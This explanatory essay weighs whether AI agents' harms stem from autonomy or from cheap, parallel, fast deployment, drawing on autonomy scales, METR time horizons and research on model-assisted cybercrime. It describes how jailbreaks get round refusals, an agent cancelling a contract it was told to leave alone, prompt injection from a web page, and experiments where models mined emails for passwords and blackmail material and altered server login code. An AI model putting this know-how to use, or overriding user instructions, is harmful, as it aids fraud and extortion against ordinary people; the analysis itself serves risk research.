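# Do the harms of AI agents come from autonomy or from scale and low cost?

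## Two explanations of why AI agents are dangerous

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world, such as a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a program that runs code. Businesses began to adopt agents widely in 2025. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an important difference between agents and earlier generative AI, which only produced text or images on request, is that agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

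People who think AI agents are dangerous disagree about why. Some point to autonomy, because software now makes decisions that a person used to make. Others point to scale and low cost, because an action that once took an hour of somebody's time now costs a few cents of computing, and one operator can start thousands of such actions at once. Many agents are both autonomous and cheap to run at scale, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. But they lead to different precautions, and a precaution aimed at the wrong cause may do very little.

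### What an AI agent is

Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of model that produces the text in ChatGPT and similar products. Developers surround the model with ordinary software called scaffolding, which sends the model its instructions, turns its output into clicks, commands or messages, and returns the results so that the model can produce the next step. This loop runs until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a user often states the goal in everyday language, and the agent pursues it using memory, a computer interface and a browser, with much less human oversight or help than earlier systems needed.

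Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of shoes. A chatbot can explain the shop's returns policy and draft a polite message, but the customer still has to do everything, and a wrong answer has no effect until the customer acts on it. A script (an ordinary program that follows fixed steps) can take actions itself, and the shop may use one to issue thousands of return labels a day. But a programmer wrote each step in advance, so the script fails when the order number is missing. An agent given the request "return these shoes" finds the receipt in the customer's email, fills in the form and books a pickup. If the form contains an unexpected question, the agent looks for the answer. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), an account of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, reports that Google previewed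 an agent for this task in May 2024.

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it acts directly, and from a script in that it decides how to reach a goal that someone else set.

No agreed line separates agents from other systems. Toner and colleagues prefer to describe systems as more or less agentic, depending on how complex their goals and surroundings are, how much they make their own plans, and whether they act directly or only advise. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, part of a catalogue of agent products, has a similar list: autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment, and generality. Both lists describe a single agent and leave out how many copies are running and what each one costs. Anyone who starts from such a definition and asks what could go wrong will tend to find the answer in autonomy, because the definition includes autonomy but not scale. This is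 a reason for some caution about how natural the autonomy explanation feels.

### Danger from ceding control

The best-known statement of the autonomy explanation is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. They argue that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise", where control means the power to decide what the program does and when. They rank agents on five levels, from a model whose output does not affect how the program runs to a system that writes and runs new code. They object only to building systems at the top level, and think that lower-level "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

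According to the autonomy explanation, agents are dangerous because no person is in a position to notice a harmful action and stop it. Language models make errors, and in a process of many steps, an error in one step carries into the next. Steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm that nobody foresaw. An agent connected to its owner's bank account for shopping can also empty the account. With the most autonomous agents, developers cannot block a dangerous action beforehand, because the agent can write code for actions they never listed.

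Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by reasoning about how increasing autonomy would affect fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They drew these values from descriptions of agents in marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They mark the risk as growing with autonomy for nine of the values, and see risks and benefits growing together for the other five, which include efficiency and equity. Their argument is careful, but they did not count the harms that systems at each level had caused. One of the nine ratings is also doubtful, because they mark the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy but write that those risks exist at every level, including the lowest.

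The bank example does not separate autonomy from access, meaning the accounts, tools and systems an agent can use. An agent can empty an account only if somebody has given it access, and a badly written script with the same access could do the same damage without any autonomy. Later statements of the view also combine autonomy with other factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the loss of human oversight as a risk that "scales with the degree of autonomy granted", but the same sentence lists growing capability and broader access to tools as causes too. All three may well matter, but a developer can change one without changing the others.

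Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, emphasizes how long agents can act without a human stepping in. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, he says that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. An agent could run unsupervised while following a rigid plan, so this worry differs slightly from the one about systems that write their own code.

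### Danger from efficiency

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) gives a different explanation. Its single argument is that companies build AI systems because the systems are ruthlessly efficient, and that this efficiency leads directly to harm. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who specialises in attacks on machine-learning systems, wrote the essay in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

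His first example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get money or passwords out of people. Generic phishing emails cost almost nothing and fool few people. A message written for one particular victim works much better, but a person needs hours or days to research it, so criminals reserve the method for targets worth the expense. A model might do the research in minutes or hours for a tiny fraction of the price. Ordinary people would then become worth attacking, even if the model's messages were only adequate.

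Carlini deliberately leaves superhuman skill out of the argument. He writes that it would obviously be bad if models could find serious flaws in the most widely used software, but that he would rather discuss attacks that do damage because they scale than attacks that need great intelligence. That case has since become much less hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that new models have abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. So capability, or how hard a task a system can complete, is a possible cause of harm separate from autonomy and scale, although the phishing argument does not depend on it.

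Two other features of AI systems extend the argument beyond crime. First, an employer has to train each new worker, whereas once a model has learned a job, a million copies can do it immediately. Second, small errors add up. Carlini finds it entirely plausible that a billion dollars of harm could fall on a few hundred million people, at a few dollars each, though he does not expect one failure to cost billions because he assumes that organisations will guard against that. A tenant-screening model that wrongly rejects applicants also spreads harm across many people, and those it rejects have no way of learning why.

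The word "ruthless" refers to Carlini's claim that a model will never refuse, which is separate from the point about cost. Large-scale harmful work, such as mass surveillance, used to need staff, who could object, talk to the press or resign. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Carlini answers that people get round this training with specially constructed text (a "jailbreak") or a cover story that the model cannot check. In this part of the argument, the danger is that machines do what people tell them, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that machines will decide for themselves.

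Two months after the essay, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) put the point in economic terms in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They argue that attackers have concentrated on software with millions of users because finding a flaw took so much skilled labour. Language models can instead find thousands of easy flaws in products that have only thousands of users each. Some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely in May 2025, but the incentive to run them grows as models get cheaper. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, similarly concludes that some tools lower the cost of crime, and that large-scale use of high-stakes tools amplifies risk. However, its list of five attributes that make agent tools riskier is mixed, and includes both breadth of use and the move from tools that only perceive to tools that act.

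Cheap mass action is not new, since scripts have sent email by the million for decades. Carlini thinks the price has now fallen for work that requires some judgement about a particular person or piece of software. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reasonably reply that this work became cheap because the agent now exercises the judgement. If the low cost is impossible without the agent's independence, then the two explanations describe the same cause.

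Put in a form that evidence could count against, the scale explanation is the following claim:

> The main new danger of AI agents comes from cheap, parallel and fast deployment. How much each agent decides for itself matters less.

"Cheap" means that one more attempt takes little computing and human time, "parallel" that many copies work at once, and "fast" that actions finish before anyone can respond. "New" restricts the claim to the harm agents add to what people, chatbots and scripts could already do. "Main" makes the claim a comparison, so a few harms that clearly come from autonomy would not refute it. The claim is also more specific than Carlini's, because he calls efficiency the one central factor that magnifies every threat on his list but does not rank it against autonomy.

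Autonomy can still be dangerous if the claim is true, and Carlini gives an example. He writes that a system able to cause human extinction would need a high degree of agency, which he defines as "the ability to take actions without human oversight", because people who reviewed such a plan would reject it. He considers this outcome less likely than the others and expects it later, but he does not dismiss it. Capability can matter too. He thinks large-scale phishing needs models little better than those of early 2025, while mass unemployment needs considerably better ones. On the other side, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk from scale when they warn that criminals could hijack agents to carry out large-scale automated attacks.

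### Approval rules and volume limits

Suppose a regulator can impose only one rule on agents like the one that returns shoes. The regulator might require a person's approval before each action that spends money or makes a commitment. This is feasible even for very capable agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a capable agent still has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Or the regulator might limit volume, for example by allowing each operator twenty refund claims a day.

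If the agent misreads the customer's inbox and is about to send back the wrong pair, the approval rule gives the customer a chance to stop it. The volume limit doesn't help, because one action is enough to do the harm. If a fraudster runs ten thousand copies of the agent, each filing a false refund claim, the approval rule doesn't help, because the fraudster is the one who approves the claims. The volume limit does help, provided the shops can tell that the copies belong to one operator.

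Even in this example, the two rules are not fully independent. At thirty seconds per approval, the fraudster would need about 83 hours to approve ten thousand claims. A rule meant to restore human judgement therefore also restores some of the human labour. If fraud fell after the rule was introduced, we could not tell from that alone whether the judgement or the labour had reduced it.

Current guidance contains both kinds of rule. Bengio and colleagues list approval gates for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, designed to keep reviewers from becoming overloaded and approving requests automatically. They also recommend rate limits on an agent's use of tools, mainly to detect agents that are going beyond their permissions. They consider restricting what a single agent may access one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Researchers are still working out practices for systems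 of many agents, where small harms can add up.

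## What autonomy means

Writers on AI agents use the word "autonomy" for three different things: whether a person steps in, who picks the method, and who picks the goal. For example, if an agent is returning a pair of shoes, an approval rule puts a person between the agent and the shop. The agent still works out how to return the shoes, and the rule is based on the assumption that it is trying to return them.

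An agent runs unsupervised when it acts for some time without a human taking part. It has a choice of means when it decides how to reach a goal that someone else set, and a choice of ends when it pursues a goal that nobody set.

Older definitions of autonomy disagree about which of these it means. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) quote two in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. The roboticist George Bekey defined autonomy as a machine's ability to work for a long time without an operator, which corresponds to running unsupervised. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it learns from its perceptions, which is closer to choice of means. A welding robot that repeats one movement all night is autonomous by Bekey's definition but hardly at all by Russell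 and Norvig's. Some researchers explicitly exclude choice of ends. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which describes 30 widely used agents, uses the word only for automation with no human in the loop, "rather than independent volition".

Unlike the welding robot, which runs unsupervised without choosing anything, a system can choose how to pursue a goal but need a person to carry out each step. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and came up with entirely new moves. If a person played each of AlphaZero's moves only after agreeing to it, the program would pick every move but could not act without that person. Its developers set the goal of winning.

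It is harder to find an example of choice of ends alone. A shopping assistant might, through some accident of training, favour one brand of shoe. If it can only sort a list, has one way of sorting, and needs the customer's approval for every purchase, it pursues a goal that nobody set, under constant supervision and with no choice of means. The example is contrived, and current agents mostly do not work this way. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton write that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, which choose only sub-goals and plans. They think nothing in the idea of agency requires this limit, since humans and other natural agents revise their final goals too.

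### Three published scales

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng and two colleagues at the University of Washington rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a single agent, keeping its model, tools and computer the same, and a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked.
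2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent drafts, and the two divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice. The agent plans and carries out the work, stopping to ask which literature to explore further.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, hits an obstacle it cannot get past or wants a signature on an important action. It chooses the datasets itself.
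5. As an observer, the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. The finished report simply arrives.

The agent runs unsupervised for longer at each successive level. Its freedom to choose the means grows mostly over the first three levels, as planning passes from the user to the agent. The last step, where the user goes from approver to observer, mainly removes supervision. The agent doesn't choose the ends at any level, since even at the top one it is writing the report that the user asked for.

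Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An agent that has to ask a second agent before every step would therefore rank low on their scale, even if no person saw any of the steps. By the definition given above, both agents would be running unsupervised despite the approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues base their five levels on the program's structure instead. A shoe shop's customer service software could be at any of them. At the lowest level, the model writes a reply and the program prints it. At the second, the model's answer determines which of two paths the program takes, perhaps returns or complaints. At the third, the model picks a tool, such as the one that issues refunds, and fills in the details. At the fourth, it also controls whether the program takes another step and which one. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

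This scale measures almost only how far an agent chooses its own means. It doesn't measure how closely people supervise the agent. A first-level program could summarise every incoming email for a year with nobody looking, and a fifth-level agent could show each new piece of code to an engineer before running it. Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels correspond to less input from the user as well as less code from the developers, but these don't always go together. Even at the fifth level, the goal still comes from the user's request. "Proactivity", by which they mean goal-directed behaviour that no user directly specified, appears in a separate list of features that an agent may have at any level. They conclude that risk grows as users cede control, but their levels mostly measure control over methods.

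Chan and colleagues do not use levels. They name four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
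- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

One example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers and compiles the notes, while a more agentic system can do all of this given only the topic.

Underspecification is autonomy in the sense of choosing means, and directness of impact is autonomy in the sense of running unsupervised. Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness and overlaps somewhat with the other three characteristics. They consider many factory robots highly autonomous but not agents, since the robots affect only the product in front of them. Goal-directedness is how consistently a system pursues an objective, whoever chose it, so it differs from choice of ends. An agent that single-mindedly pursues its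 user's goal would score high. Long-term planning fits none of the three senses of autonomy and is closer to capability.

A high score on any of these scales is therefore no evidence that a system has goals of its own.

### Capability and permission

Autonomy is different from capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to get approval before it acts, and a weak agent may run unsupervised all day if its task is simple enough.

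The time horizon, the best-known measure of agents' capability, is easy to mistake for a measure of autonomy because its unit is time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes humans. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated page, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom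 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do. METR states in its FAQ that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works alone for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure what an agent is allowed to do without approval. An employer could require approval for every command from the agent with the longest horizon, and its horizon would stay the same.

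The measure also leaves out scale. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault.

The horizon is an imperfect measure even of capability. Among tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours,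 though both are tenfold increases. Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for the November update, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Researchers have to study how people use agents to find out how much independence they grant them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In three months, the longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stretch was about 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. A survey cited in *How are AI agents used?* also suggests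 that people grant agents little independence. In it, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

Permission and capability may still rise together in practice, if people stop checking agents that rarely fail. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without asking than new users did. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have been supervising it differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

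Autonomy and capability are hard to separate in a test. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent alone, then adding human help in stages until it reaches a passing score. The stage at which it passes would be its level of autonomy. But this test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. A developer could sell an agent that passed alone in a product that requires the user to approve every step, and the agent would then have little autonomy.

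### Access

In *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute separates autonomy from access by what someone would have to change to alter each. Autonomy depends on how someone configures the system. Voice assistants such as Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while a user can set Claude Code to take many steps from a single instruction. Access depends on which tools the system has. ChatGPT can read a person's Google Drive files only if that person connects it to the drive or gives it another way in, such as a browser and a password.

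An agent can therefore have a lot of autonomy without being able to do much, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, and another that has many tools but regularly asks for feedback. The first has more autonomy, but the second could do more damage with a single mistaken action.

Stein's data on access cover tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Some only read information, some help with analysis, and others, which Stein calls action tools, change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent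 operate a browser or a whole computer.

This trend doesn't establish that autonomy has risen, because an agent with a payment tool may have to ask before each payment, and download figures don't show whether it does. The figures are also an imperfect measure of access. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download records, which count installations rather than actions and may mostly reflect developers trying out tools. Still, a trend this large makes it plausible that some of the recent growth in risk comes from what agents can access. Stein argues that an agent's model determines whether it tends to misbehave, and that its tools determine whether this tendency leads to harmful actions.

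Access and choice of means overlap when an agent can run any code, because it then has far more ways to reach a goal than an agent whose only tool sends cryptocurrency. The highest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale therefore involves both freedom over methods and very broad access. If agents at that level turn out to cause more harm, we won't be able to tell from the level alone which of the two was responsible.

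### Five test cases

| Case | Runs unsupervised | Choice of means | Choice of ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Self-spreading worm | Yes | No | No |
| Trading program with fixed rules | Yes | No | No |
| Agent with a one-line order | Depends on its settings | Yes | No |
| Agent that breaks an instruction | Depends on its settings | Usually | Unclear |

A thermostat may run for years without anyone touching it, but it has only one response to cold and one to heat. Chai and Railton place motion-sensitive light switches at the bottom of their range of agents for the same reason. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout is a little higher.

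A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anybody's help. It may reach machines its author never thought of, but a conventional worm doesn't choose to spread, since its author wrote both the method of spreading and the instruction to do it. The worm has the same row in the table as the thermostat, yet it can do far more harm, such as disabling thousands of computers. None of the three senses of autonomy explains that difference. Unlike the thermostat, the worm has access to other people's machines, an author who wanted to get into them, and a way to multiply.

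The first definition works poorly for the trading program, which might place thousands of orders in the one second before a person looks at it. Measured by time, the program is more closely supervised than an agent that spends an hour writing a report, but it takes many more actions without review. For fast systems, the number of actions between human checks is a better measure than the time between them. But that number grows with speed, so this sense of autonomy cannot be completely separated from scale.

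What counts as a human step is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without reading them. A person who clicks "yes" four hundred times a day formally supervises the agent and does some of the work, but exercises very little judgement.

When an agent gets a one-line order, it can be unclear whether it is choosing only the means or also the goal. Suppose a user types "lower my electricity bill" and goes to bed, and the agent compares tariffs, opens an account with a new supplier and closes the old one. The user didn't ask it to close an account, but this is a sub-goal that serves the order, so it counts as a choice of means. So does turning the heating off all night, even if the user wakes up furious. Vaguer orders are harder to classify. An agent told to "improve my finances" has to decide what counts as an improvement, so it partly chooses the goal, and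 there is no obvious point at which interpreting an order becomes replacing it.

Suppose the same user had added "don't touch my broadband contract", and the agent cancelled it anyway. The agent may have lost track of the instruction during a long task, which is a mistake, and Chan and colleagues treat mistakes and bugs as distinct from agency. It may have found a cheaper deal that combined electricity and broadband, in which case it used a forbidden means to the user's own end. Or it may have followed a command that an attacker hid in a web page, in which case the goal came from the attacker rather than the agent. Only if none of these explanations holds does it become a serious possibility that the agent chose its own end.

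The record of what the agent did could look the same in every case. Investigators would learn more by rerunning the agent under changed conditions, for instance without the combined deal. If it then left the broadband alone, it had probably changed the broadband the first time to get the lower bill.

Sometimes even a complete explanation leaves the classification open. Chan and colleagues mention prediction algorithms that can end up shifting users' interests rather than getting better at predicting them. The designers set accurate prediction as the measurable objective, and changing people is one way to score well on it. If the goal is the objective as written, the algorithm has found an unwelcome means to it. But if the goal is what the designers intended, which was to learn what people already like, the algorithm is pursuing something that nobody set.

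## What scale means

Scale is the number of actions a system takes or the number of copies of it that run, in total or at once. A computer worm can do far more harm than an equally autonomous thermostat, partly because of its scale. According to the scale explanation, AI agents are dangerous because they are cheap, fast and can run in parallel. Agents often have all three properties, but any one of them can cause harm without the others.

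### Cheap, parallel and fast

Low marginal cost is enough to make some crimes profitable, even when an agent works no faster than a person. Suppose a swindler runs one copy of an agent that writes to small shops demanding $40 for a fake bill. It writes a letter every ten minutes, around the clock, or about 52,000 a year. If each letter costs a cent and one shop in five hundred pays, the swindle brings in roughly $4,200 a year for $530 of computing. Nobody would have run it by hand, because a clerk on $15 an hour would cost $2.50 a letter and the average letter earns only eight cents.

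The number of agents can matter even when they are neither cheap nor fast. A government that wants a policy to look popular might run 50,000 fake accounts during the week of a debate. It could spend heavily on each account and have each one post no faster than a real person. The accounts would still mislead readers because they all post in the same week, an effect that one account posting steadily for a century would not have.

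Speed can matter on its own in a trading program. A single copy on very expensive hardware can react to a price before any person has read it, which a thousand slower copies could not do. If the program has a fault, it may lose a fortune before anyone can shut it off.

The three properties affect one another. A hundred slow copies can match one fast copy if the work divides neatly, as METR's thousand maths problems do, and a faster program may also be cheaper because it occupies a machine for less time. But the properties call for different precautions. A charge of ten cents a letter would end the invoice swindle without affecting the government or the trader, while a compulsory one-minute delay would ruin the trader's strategy but barely affect the swindler.

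### Why most possible attacks never happen

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out what cost means for online crime when the internet had about two billion users, well before language models could write a convincing email. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes C(N) for the cost of attacking N people and calls an attack scalable when

> C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

An attack is scalable if attacking twice as many people costs far less than twice as much. Suppose a spammer spends $1,000 on setup and $100 per million messages. One million messages cost $1,100, and two million cost $1,200 rather than $2,200. If the spammer instead pays someone $50 to research each victim, doubling the number of victims doubles the cost, so the attack is non-scalable.

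Generic phishing, viruses and worms are scalable. Herley argues that most other attacks are not, because they take some effort for each victim. Guessing a password from the name of someone's dog is not scalable, since the attacker has to find out the dog's name. Some frauds are scalable only at first. The "Nigerian prince" fraud starts with mass email, but each person who replies needs hours of individual persuasion. Nobody can attack millions of people discreetly, so scalable attacks alert defenders and attract competing criminals.

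An attacker who wants money also has to make a profit on average:

> E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the expected gain from an attack, averaged over failures and successes, and C is the cost of an attack, including the cost of finding victims and of turning stolen access into cash. Herley argues that C is never quite zero, because if it were, criminals would attack everyone continuously and spam would overwhelm all other email.

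Many attacks that work in a laboratory fail this condition because the attacker cannot tell who is worth attacking. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a viable victim, meaning someone who would fall for the attack and yield more money than it costs. The attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, so they must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000).

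In a town of a million people, 100 would be viable victims. If half of them shared a telltale feature, the attacker would have 50 good targets and could afford only about a thousand false leads among the other 999,900 residents. Sorting people this accurately is very hard. Herley notes that a mammogram, after decades of refinement, is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it. An attacker who cannot sort well enough loses money on false leads and gives up, so the viable victims are never attacked.

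*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, adds that an attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, and so has to choose unusually valuable ones. Wealth is so concentrated that nearly everybody has less than the average. Most people are therefore not worth the trouble, which keeps them safe from most attacks even if they are careless with their passwords.

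Language models lower C, the cost of each attempt, but they do not make tailored attacks scalable in Herley's sense, because each new victim still needs more computing and the total cost still rises in proportion to the number of victims. Suppose a successful attack brings in $1,000. At $50 an attempt, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 20 succeeds, as in Herley's example. At ten cents an attempt, one success in 10,000 is enough, which is exactly the share of viable targets in the population. The attacker can then attack everyone without first identifying good targets.

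Other costs may not fall. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, and cheaper computing does not obviously increase the supply of mules.

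### Breadth and depth

Attackers have usually had to choose between breadth, which means hitting millions of people with the same crude attack, and depth, which means putting great effort into one valuable target such as a bank. Carlini and colleagues describe the choice with a simple formula:

> value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

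An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw. Developing one costs the same whether it is used against ten people or ten million, so attackers prefer popular software. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

The formula also explains why ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works the same way on everyone. Most people want their files back, so one program can target them all. Many victims would pay more to keep a particular secret, but finding it used to take a person hours, which reduced the profit on each victim.

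When tailoring is cheap, a fraudster no longer has to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each. Suppose each success brings in $1,000, and the fraudster can send a generic message, pay a person to research each target, or have a model do the research, though much worse than a person would.

| Method | Cost per target | Success rate | Average gain per target | Profit per target |
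|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | $0.001 | 1 in 200,000 | $0.005 | $0.004 |
| Research by a person | $50 | 1 in 50 | $20 | −$30 |
| Research by a model | $0.10 | 1 in 500 | $2 | $1.90 |

Across a million targets, the generic message earns $4,000, the human researchers lose $30 million, and the model earns $1.9 million, even though it succeeds only a tenth as often as the human researchers. Human research would be profitable only on targets worth more than $2,500 each.

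An attacker can tolerate an unreliable model. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model's mistakes spoil 10% of attempts, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A hospital or an airline could not accept that failure rate. This difference is one reason to expect cheap agents to cause harm before they are good enough for careful work.

The other half of the formula, development cost, has also changed. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 Chrome extensions with under a thousand users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that 19 were right, including three that identified serious flaws. The computing cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, which was too much for software with so few users. The model could not yet turn the flaws into working exploits.

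By November 2026, a model that anyone can download could build working exploits for Firefox, one of the world's main browsers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 did this for six versions at about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so the development cost was a tiny fraction of a cent per user. Lower cost is only part of the explanation, because capability also improved. The 2025 model could not have built these exploits at any price.

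### The Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether a model could find each victim's secrets. They used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company, as a stand-in for the contents of hacked computers.

They first searched for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers. A conventional scanning tool from Google processed the whole collection for $1.50. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were correct. A language model found over 600 and was right more than 95% of the time, but in 2025 even the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, at least 40 times as much as Google's tool. For an attacker who could check the results for free, the model was the better choice only if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

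The researchers had no conventional tool to compare against for blackmail, because finding blackmail material requires understanding how people are related. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague, partly because he discussed groceries with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running Claude on the whole email collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

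The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks. The emails had been public for more than twenty years, so the model's training data may have included them. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact counts, since people emailed passwords to each other more freely in 2002 than they do now.

The blackmail search needed very little autonomy. The model read the emails it was given and answered one question. It used no tools and took no actions, so it was not an agent. A private detective could have found the affair in the same emails, but the model made the search cheap enough to try on 150 people who were not under suspicion.

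In another of their experiments, autonomy made the attack cheap. They gave an agent control of five web servers, each running different software, and told it to record users' passwords. With the same instructions each time, it found the login code and altered it correctly on all five. A programmer could have done the same, but only by writing a separate attack for each kind of server. The agent needed just one set of instructions because it worked out how to carry them out on each server. Any human help would also have added to the cost, since a minute of supervision at $20 an hour costs 33 cents.

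### Prices since 2025

AI models are quickly getting cheaper to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science at about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

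If the price of searching emails fell at Roodman's average rate, it dropped about 47-fold in the eighteen months after May 2025. A $3,000 blackmail search would then cost around $64, or 43 cents per employee. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, so this is only a rough estimate.

Other measures show much slower price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the advertised prices of 3,208 models, adjusted for quality, fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models produce far more text before answering. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks depended on using more expensive models.

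These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, which is what matters to a criminal whose task stays the same, such as reading stolen email. Someone who always needs the best available model, perhaps to find flaws in well-defended software, may save little or nothing. So the price evidence supports the scale explanation best for large numbers of easy attacks.

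### Changes in degree and changes in kind

In *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier expects AI to matter mostly by doing what people already do competently, but with differences in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. He argues that when these differences are large enough, a change in degree can become a change in kind, so a great deal more of a familiar activity can be a new danger.

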